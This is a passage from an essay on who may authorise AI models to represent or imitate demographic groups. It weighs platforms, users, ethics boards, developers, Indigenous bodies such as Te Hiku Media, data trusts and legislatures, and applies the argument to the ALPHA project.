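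The platform may also have produced the preference it records. Suppose it shows a group 7,000 gambling ads and 3,000 ads for savings accounts, and people click on 2% of each. The group makes 140 clicks on gambling and 60 on savings. A model trained on the clicks alone would estimate that the group favors gambling by 70% to 30%. If the platform then chose ads in those proportions, the next month's clicks would seem to confirm the estimate.

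Dividing clicks by impressions corrects this error, since both rates are 2%. It does not help if months of gambling ads have given people a taste for gambling. To detect that, researchers would need to randomize what people see over a long period and compare their later choices. They would then learn what caused the taste, but not whether people are glad to have it.

Li notes that people also adapt their preferences to what they think they can get. A woman who has been turned down for several promotions may stop looking at ads for senior jobs. If a model infers from this that women like her are not ambitious, it may recommend junior jobs to her and to others who never gave up.

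Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention a study in which leading chatbots advised women and minorities to request up to $120,000 less than equally qualified white men for the same job. They cite it as a reason to align models better. But if women in a field have learned to ask for less, a model trained on their behavior could give the same advice even if it matched that behavior perfectly. When a woman asks what salary to request, the model can mention that women in her field tend to ask for less, but it should base its recommendation on what the job pays.

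## Deciding who may give permission on a group's behalf

A woman can refuse salary advice based on what other women do, but she can't refuse it on behalf of all the women in her field. An inference about a group concerns every member, so permission would have to come from someone entitled to speak for them all. Most demographic groups have no such person. A diagram in the ALPHA paper by Bhattacharyya and colleagues illustrates a trained model giving yes or no answers on legal abortion for "Texan Males" and "Texan Females". Roughly two million men aged 25 to 34 live in Texas. They never joined an organization as a group or elected anyone to lead them, and each man leaves the group when he turns 35 or moves out of the state. Sorensen and colleagues, who defined the main forms of pluralistic alignment, deliberately left open whom a model should be aligned to.

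The absence of anyone who can give permission for a group doesn't mean that a developer needs none. The assumption that it does resembles what the Māori scholar Katharina Ruckstuhl describes as *datum nullius*, data belonging to no one. The phrase echoes *terra nullius*, the legal fiction under which colonizers treated inhabited land as free to take. Nobody has taken anything comparable from young Texans. The lack of a spokesman may explain why nobody objected to ALPHA on their behalf, but it doesn't show that they had no grounds to object.

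### What speaking for a group requires

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation. One is authorization, in which an earlier act such as an election gives someone the right to act for others and binds them to what he does within the limits of that right. Another is accountability, meaning they can judge him afterward and remove him. A representative may also simply resemble the people he stands for, as a good survey sample does.

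Pitkin found each of these accounts of representation incomplete. A leader elected for life could ignore his voters, and a perfectly representative sample has no instructions from anyone. In her view, representing people means acting in their interests while remaining responsive to them. A representative who goes against their wishes owes them a good explanation.

ALPHA's scores measure only how closely a model matches a group's survey answers. A model that scored 100 would match them exactly, but the group would not have appointed it and could not dismiss it.

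Pitkin was thinking mostly of elected politicians. Michael Saward, in *The Representative Claim* (2006), studied people who claim to speak for others without being elected. One of his examples is the singer Bono, who said he represented many Africans who had no voice and admitted they had not asked him to. Saward distinguishes the real people from the picture of them that a claim gives its audience. He thinks such a claim can become legitimate if the people it concerns accept it, which requires that they know about it and are free to reject it.

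A company that presents a model's answers as the views of older women in Ohio is claiming to speak for them. It makes this claim to its users, and the women may never see the answers, so their silence doesn't count as acceptance.

To judge whether a candidate may give permission on a group's behalf, an assessor can ask who appointed it and for what purpose, whether it responds to the group's members, and whether they can reject what it does.

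### The platform, its users and an ethics board

The platform is the easiest party to ask. Meta holds the data, knows how its ad system produced them, and is the only organization that could contact the users behind ALPHA's figures. A project also needs to comply with Meta's terms. Meta can grant access to the data, but that doesn't entitle it to decide what the project says about those users.

*Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes how researchers used YouTube videos to write guidelines for transcribing the dialect, relying on the license in YouTube's terms. That license covers copying and adapting videos, but it does not include any judgment by Aboriginal people about how software should handle their speech. An Indigenous-owned consultancy designed the pictures used to prompt speakers in another part of the work. The consultancy could contribute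 knowledge that YouTube lacked, but hiring it did not give the researchers a community's permission either.

Individual users have the best claim to decide about their own records, but their consent does not cover inferences about anyone else, as the Amazon purchase records showed. Adding more volunteers does not solve this. If 90% of young Texan men agreed to let a model represent men like them, each would have given up only his own objection. A union contract can bind workers who voted against it because the law and the union's rules provide for that in advance, but young Texan men have no such rules.

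An ethics board is more independent than the platform and can consider people who are absent. Its members may know the history of research abuses and can demand changes before a study starts. But a university or company appoints them, usually to protect the individuals in a study. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a thesis on dialects in New Zealand, did not need a formal application to the ethics committee because it used public datasets and published no identifying information. ALPHA's percentages would probably not need one either.

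The Navajo Nation has its own research review board and banned genetic research on its members in 2002. The board can refuse research on the nation's behalf because the nation's government created it, while a university board could not do so even if its members were better trained.

### The developer and the consultations it runs

An AI developer understands its model, can correct it, and is accountable for the model's behavior. It may also choose a default in its own name. A company that states "we think our model should present both sides" speaks only for itself. If it adds "because this is what older women want", it needs evidence about them, and if it claims their approval, it needs a mandate from them. The company also profits from the model, which gives it a reason to interpret these women's wishes in ways that suit it.

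Asking the public makes a developer better informed. Wein reports that a poll of Americans greatly changed the moral approach of Anthropic's staff, and that the company later studied the views of 81,000 existing users of its service. Even a perfect sample would have given Anthropic only resemblance in Pitkin's sense, because no one else had authorized the participants to speak for them.

Whether a consultation gives participants any authority depends mostly on who controls the decision afterward. OpenAI chose which proposals from its 2025 survey to adopt, so the participants only advised it. Collective Constitutional AI gave participants more authority because their votes determined the rules for one experimental model, but Anthropic still decided what to do with that model.

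In 2009, Facebook promised that user votes on its policies would be binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 669,000 people voted on changes that included abolishing these votes, and 88% opposed the changes. Facebook had about a billion users, so fewer than one in a thousand had voted. The company treated the result as advice and made the changes. Such a small turnout would have been a poor mandate for either side, but Facebook had also set the threshold, run the vote and decided how to publicize it.

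Ireland consulted a Citizens' Assembly on abortion but left the decision to voters. In 2017, after careful deliberation, the assembly's 99 ordinary members, who were chosen to resemble the population, recommended replacing the constitution's near-total ban. The recommendation had no force until voters approved the change in a referendum the next year, by 66% to 34%.

A developer could come closer to this by letting an independent organization choose the participants and write the questions, and by promising in advance to follow the result. The promise would bind the company but not the millions of people whom the participants resemble.

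### Organizations that speak for their members

Some groups already have organizations that represent them. AARP, an American association for people aged 50 and over, has tens of millions of members and lobbies on their behalf. When it supported a Medicare drug law in 2003, tens of thousands of members resigned. Resigning let them punish an organization that had misjudged them, which nobody can do to a model. But many members join for the discounts, and many older Americans never join. AARP would be a good adviser on how a chatbot should talk about older women in Ohio, but it could not consent for them.

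Indigenous peoples have a better claim to decide collectively, because many have their own governments, membership rules and recognized rights as peoples. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) sets out what this means for data. A network of Indigenous data organizations and individuals developed the principles in consultation with Indigenous peoples, scholars, nonprofits and governments. Their concerns included secondary use of data and how rarely communities shared in the benefits.

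CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The community should gain from the data, for example through better services or a share of the profits. It should have power over how others collect and use data about its people, lands and culture. People who work with the data should build relationships with the community and help it develop its own skills. They should also judge harms and benefits by the community's values and consider future uses. CARE complements the earlier FAIR principles, which aim to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but don't prevent it from being used against the people it describes.

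CARE is not a law, and it doesn't identify who within a people holds the authority. Māori organizations in New Zealand have worked out more of the details. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, approved its charter in Auckland in April 2016. Māori data principles reproduced in the course text *Respectful Handling of Data* call for free, prior and informed consent, and for stronger governance to make up for it where consent is less defined. The second rule is useful for projects like ALPHA, whose researchers could not ask the people counted in the data for consent.

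### How Te Hiku Media controls Māori speech data

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster that belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand. It began in 1990 as a radio station and recorded fluent Māori speakers for decades. According to its own account, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), elders and other native speakers met in May 2013 and passed two resolutions that began its move into digital work. They also confirmed that its purpose is to pass the region's language from one generation to the next.

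The station, Te Hiku, later wanted to transcribe thousands of hours of recordings. In 2018 it set out to teach computers Māori. *Power to the People?* (2022) reports that Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used such data to build a transcription tool and a synthetic voice. The community also had to keep companies from obtaining the recordings.

Te Hiku acts as *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the data and does not regard itself as the owner. It does so under a license based on Māori custom, and benefits from the data must flow back to the data's source. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers access to its language software, extends guardianship to models derived from the data, but people who submit their own recordings for processing remain the guardians of those recordings.

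Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that anyone who wants access must sign a legally binding agreement not to use the software for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data, or to build collections of Māori text or speech. A Māori teacher can therefore get a pronunciation tool without a marketing company getting the material to make its own.

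Others have accepted Te Hiku's authority, which in Saward's terms means that an audience accepts the claim. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022) describes data that was prepared in consultation with the station and placed under its license. A New Zealand government lab made the license its default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. The better evidence comes from the tribes, whose trustees oversee the station. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, also chairs one tribe's assembly, as National Indigenous Times' *Teaching the machines to speak* (2025) notes. His two roles connect the station closely to a tribal government, but they also give one person a good deal of power.

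This authority has limits. About 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the region, so a meeting there can easily leave them out. The station says its license will evolve "as we see fit", which leaves it unclear how members could stop a change. The five tribes also cannot speak for all Māori. The app Te Hiku released for tribal broadcasters reflects this by leaving each broadcaster in control of its own material.

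The license binds only people who need Te Hiku's permission. OpenAI trained Whisper, its 2022 speech recognition model, on web audio that included more than 1,000 hours labeled as Māori, and Te Hiku objected. Kukutai notes that New Zealand's Privacy Act recognizes no collective right to privacy. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports technologist Amber Craig's warning that data and AI systems still extract and commodify Indigenous knowledge without consent. One response is to control the storage too, as in the network run by the data arm of a tribal leaders' group that Mathieson (2026) describes in *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty*.

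Speech recordings also differ from inferred values, because permission to teach a computer how people pronounce words does not include permission to tell users what those people believe. Tribes do use group statistics, however. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they used aggregate data on Māori vaccination to decide which neighborhoods needed help. The figures were much like ALPHA's in form, but an organization answerable to the group chose their purpose.

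### What data trusts and cooperatives have achieved

People who have no tribe or association can create a data trust, in which trustees control their data, or their legal rights over it, and must act in the beneficiaries' interests. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed in 2019 that people choose among many trusts. One might favor medical research, while another might refuse almost every request. A trustee has more time than a user to read terms and can bargain for thousands of people at once.

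So far, more trusts have been pilots than lasting institutions. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed one to oversee data from sensors in a new Toronto neighborhood. Critics objected to a company designing its own overseer. Sidewalk dropped the trust in 2019 and the whole project in 2020. UK Biobank, a charity with a similar role, has been far more successful. It holds health data from 500,000 volunteers, checks researchers' applications and has supported thousands of studies. Volunteers can withdraw but do not elect its board.

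Members of a data cooperative have a vote. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store their health data and decide which studies may use it. Thousands of people contributed to its study of pollen allergies. In the United States, the Driver's Seat Cooperative let drivers for companies such as Uber pool data from their phones and compare what they really earned. Both cooperatives gave members practical control over their own records, but on a small scale.

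If 20,000 young Texan men formed a cooperative, it could refuse to license their viewing histories or demand that a company test how its chatbot portrays them. But the cooperative would represent 1% of young men in Texas, and the company could buy similar records from the other 99%.

### Viljoen's case for democratic control

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that this weakness affects every approach based on individual control. She distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the horizontal relations that data create among people who share a trait. Suppose one man uploads photographs of his tattoos, and a company uses them to train software that helps police identify gang members. A different man with a similar tattoo may then be arrested. Paying the first man, or giving him a stronger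 right to refuse, would not help the second man.

Viljoen concludes that democratic institutions should weigh the interests of everyone affected when making decisions about such data. Individual consent would no longer always be necessary or sufficient. Most countries already treat a census this way, since people must answer but the law limits what officials may do with the answers. If her argument were applied to ALPHA, a Texan who has never used Facebook would have a say in what a model outputs about men like him.

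A legislature is the obvious candidate because it has authority over people who disagree and voters can replace it. Nelson argues in *What Do We Want From AI?* that societies settle their values through political argument and experiment. He cites a survey of more than 2,000 Americans in which over 90% supported principles such as free speech and equal access to civil rights, and over 80% supported privacy and protecting minority interests. Such agreement could support general limits on what models may do, but it can't settle whether a chatbot may imitate a 70-year-old. Nelson accepts that people who share a value often disagree about what it requires.

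Legislatures are also slow. Edelman and colleagues note that democratic feedback takes years or decades, while technology changes quickly. A right to take part may also mean little in practice. Kenya's constitution requires public participation in policymaking, but Wein finds that little has taken place as the country writes its AI policy.

A more serious objection is that a majority can neglect a minority. The Waitangi Tribunal (2025), which examines claims that New Zealand's government has breached its treaty with Māori, reviewed three policies that gave English priority in the public service and removed Māori from the names of public bodies or made it less prominent. Two of the policies came from a coalition agreement between governing parties. The claimants argued that the policies undermined the status of the Māori language as a treasure. A government elected by a majority may therefore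 speak poorly for Māori, even though it has authority over the whole country. A regulator can help by recognizing the problem. *Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data* (Tukaki, 2026) reports the New Zealand commissioner's view that protecting privacy must go with recognizing Māori perspectives on data.

In 1998 Iceland's parliament allowed a private company, deCODE, to build a database of the whole population's health records. The law presumed that people consented unless they opted out, and about 20,000 people, or 7% of the population, opted out. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled in favor of a woman who wanted to keep her dead father's records out of the database, because they could reveal hereditary facts about her. The database never came into operation. deCODE instead recruited volunteers, eventually including more than half of the country's adults. The case supports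 Viljoen's point that one person's data affect others. It also shows why the democratic institutions she proposes would need courts to protect people who lose a vote.

### Protecting people who disagree

Every organized group has members who disagree with its leaders, and some members also belong to another group with different interests. *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (Dalton-Reedy, 2026) reports that New Zealand's sign language board asked for more Deaf people to take part in developing AI and named Deaf Māori separately. A board made up only of hearing Māori, or only of Deaf people from other backgrounds, could miss what matters to Deaf Māori.

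An overall majority can hide disagreement between parts of a group. Suppose a group has 800 members in cities and 200 in the countryside. If 75% of the city members and 30% of the rural members approve a model, it has the support of 660 members, or 66%. Yet most rural members have rejected it, and they may be the people it portrays worst. Requiring each part of the group to approve would protect them. But if every small faction had a veto, the group might be unable to decide anything, so the rule should cover only the parts that a model describes separately or is likely to harm.

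Reserved seats are another protection. *Data Justice Stories* (2022) describes the Independent Māori Statutory Board, which raises Māori concerns, including control of data, with Auckland's council. Local tribes hold seven of its nine seats. The other two are for Māori whose tribes come from elsewhere, which gives them some representation, though little for a group that makes up most of the city's Māori population.

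The right body to give permission may also depend on the material. Under a New Zealand cultural institution's policy, published by Scoop, a guardian may be an individual, a family, a subtribe, a tribe or a legal body such as a trust board. Kukutai describes digital labels that communities attach to research data, including one for data in which several communities have rights. A developer should not pick whichever of those communities is quickest to agree.

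A group's authority can harm its own members. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), a woman challenged her tribe's rule that denied her children membership because their father was an outsider, although the children of men who married outsiders could belong. The US Supreme Court held that she could not sue the tribe over this in federal court. Respecting a people's right to govern itself can leave a dissenter with few options, so a developer should add its own protections. It can publish the level of disagreement within the group, let any user turn off answers based on their group, and set an expiry date for the permission.

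If a group refuses to let a model imitate its members, the developer has to make the model decline requests to imitate them, because removing their data is not enough.

### Matching permission to use

Some uses need no permission from the group, such as accurately reporting a survey of its members. This changes if the group provided the data under conditions, as in the Havasupai case. Permission matters more when a model answers in the members' name, because users may mistake its answers for the members' own testimony.

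The table assumes that the evidence is sound and the use is lawful.

| Candidate | Describe the group | Answer as a member | Adapt to a user | Set the default for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | May release its data, within its promises to users | No authority | No authority beyond access to its data | No authority |
| Individual user | May share her own records | May permit an imitation of herself | May agree for herself | May vote or advise |
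| Ethics board | May approve a study | May approve a labeled experiment | May approve a trial with consent | No authority |
| AI developer | May publish findings in its own name | May offer a labeled simulation, without claiming the group's approval | May offer the option | May choose for its own product and must give its reasons |
| Body chosen by the group | May set conditions for data it controls | May permit or refuse within its mandate | May recommend settings to members | May advise |
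| Legislature or regulator | May require accuracy and protect sensitive data | May require labels or ban some uses | May require consent | May set limits for all developers |

No candidate can authorize everything. A tribe could permit a chatbot that teaches children in the tribe's dialect and according to its customs, but it could not make those customs the default for users in Brazil. A legislature could forbid all chatbots from discriminating, but a law that dictated their opinions on abortion would threaten free speech. Trusts and cooperatives belong in the row for chosen bodies if they speak only for people who have joined.

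### A decision on ALPHA

Nobody appears to have asked the groups in ALPHA's data for permission. The project relied on Meta's published terms. *Aligning LLMs With Human Opinions By Teaching Them Human Behavior*, the preprint on the project's website, mentions no ethics board and no consultation with the people in the audience figures. It promised an online platform for discussing other uses of the data, which would have served people who already wanted to use the data. Adobe sponsored the work, and the US National Science Foundation partly funded it. The federal funding gave the team a reason to ask a university board to decide formally whether the work needed review, even though the board would probably have said it didn't.

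The team could have asked Meta whether its terms allowed training and asked volunteers for their opinions. *PALMs* (2026) describes separate models for the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy, trained on people's own judgments of AI answers. For groups with no organization, the team could have convened panels.

An independent polling organization could draw 50 people at random from each of the 12 adult age and gender groups. Panelists would learn where the figures came from, see examples of the model's answers, including bad ones, and hear from critics as well as the team. Each panel would then vote on whether a model may answer as a member of its group. Approval would take 34 votes, about two-thirds. If only half of a group favored giving permission, its panel would reach 34 votes less than 1% of the time. If three-quarters favored it, the panel would approve about 90% of the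 time. A panel of 50 people from across the country could not represent each state, so a model answering as a Texan would need approval from separate panels of Texans.

These panels would resemble their groups but have no mandate from them, so their approval would not be the groups' consent. The team could still promise to treat a panel's refusal as final and its approval as permission for a limited trial. If a panel approved, the team would publish how the vote split and hold a new vote after two years.

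On this basis, an assessor could reach a separate decision for each use.

- Studying whether ad delivery predicts opinion. The team may proceed without the groups' permission if Meta confirms in writing that its terms allow the work. It should leave out the figures for teenagers and publish its errors.
- Answering as a member of a group. The team may not offer this to the public. It has neither adequate evidence nor any panel's approval, and approval would not make up for the missing evidence.
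- Adapting answers to a user. Each user could agree for herself, but only after the team shows that the adapted answers serve people like her better than ordinary ones.
- Setting a default for everyone. None of the groups could authorize this. A developer would have to defend the default in its own name, and "the public agrees" would not be a sufficient reason.
- Releasing the data for any purpose. The team should withdraw the MIT License from future versions, because it allows the uses that the preprint promised to forbid. A signed agreement like Te Hiku's could limit access to research and ban political advertising. It could not recall copies that people have already downloaded.
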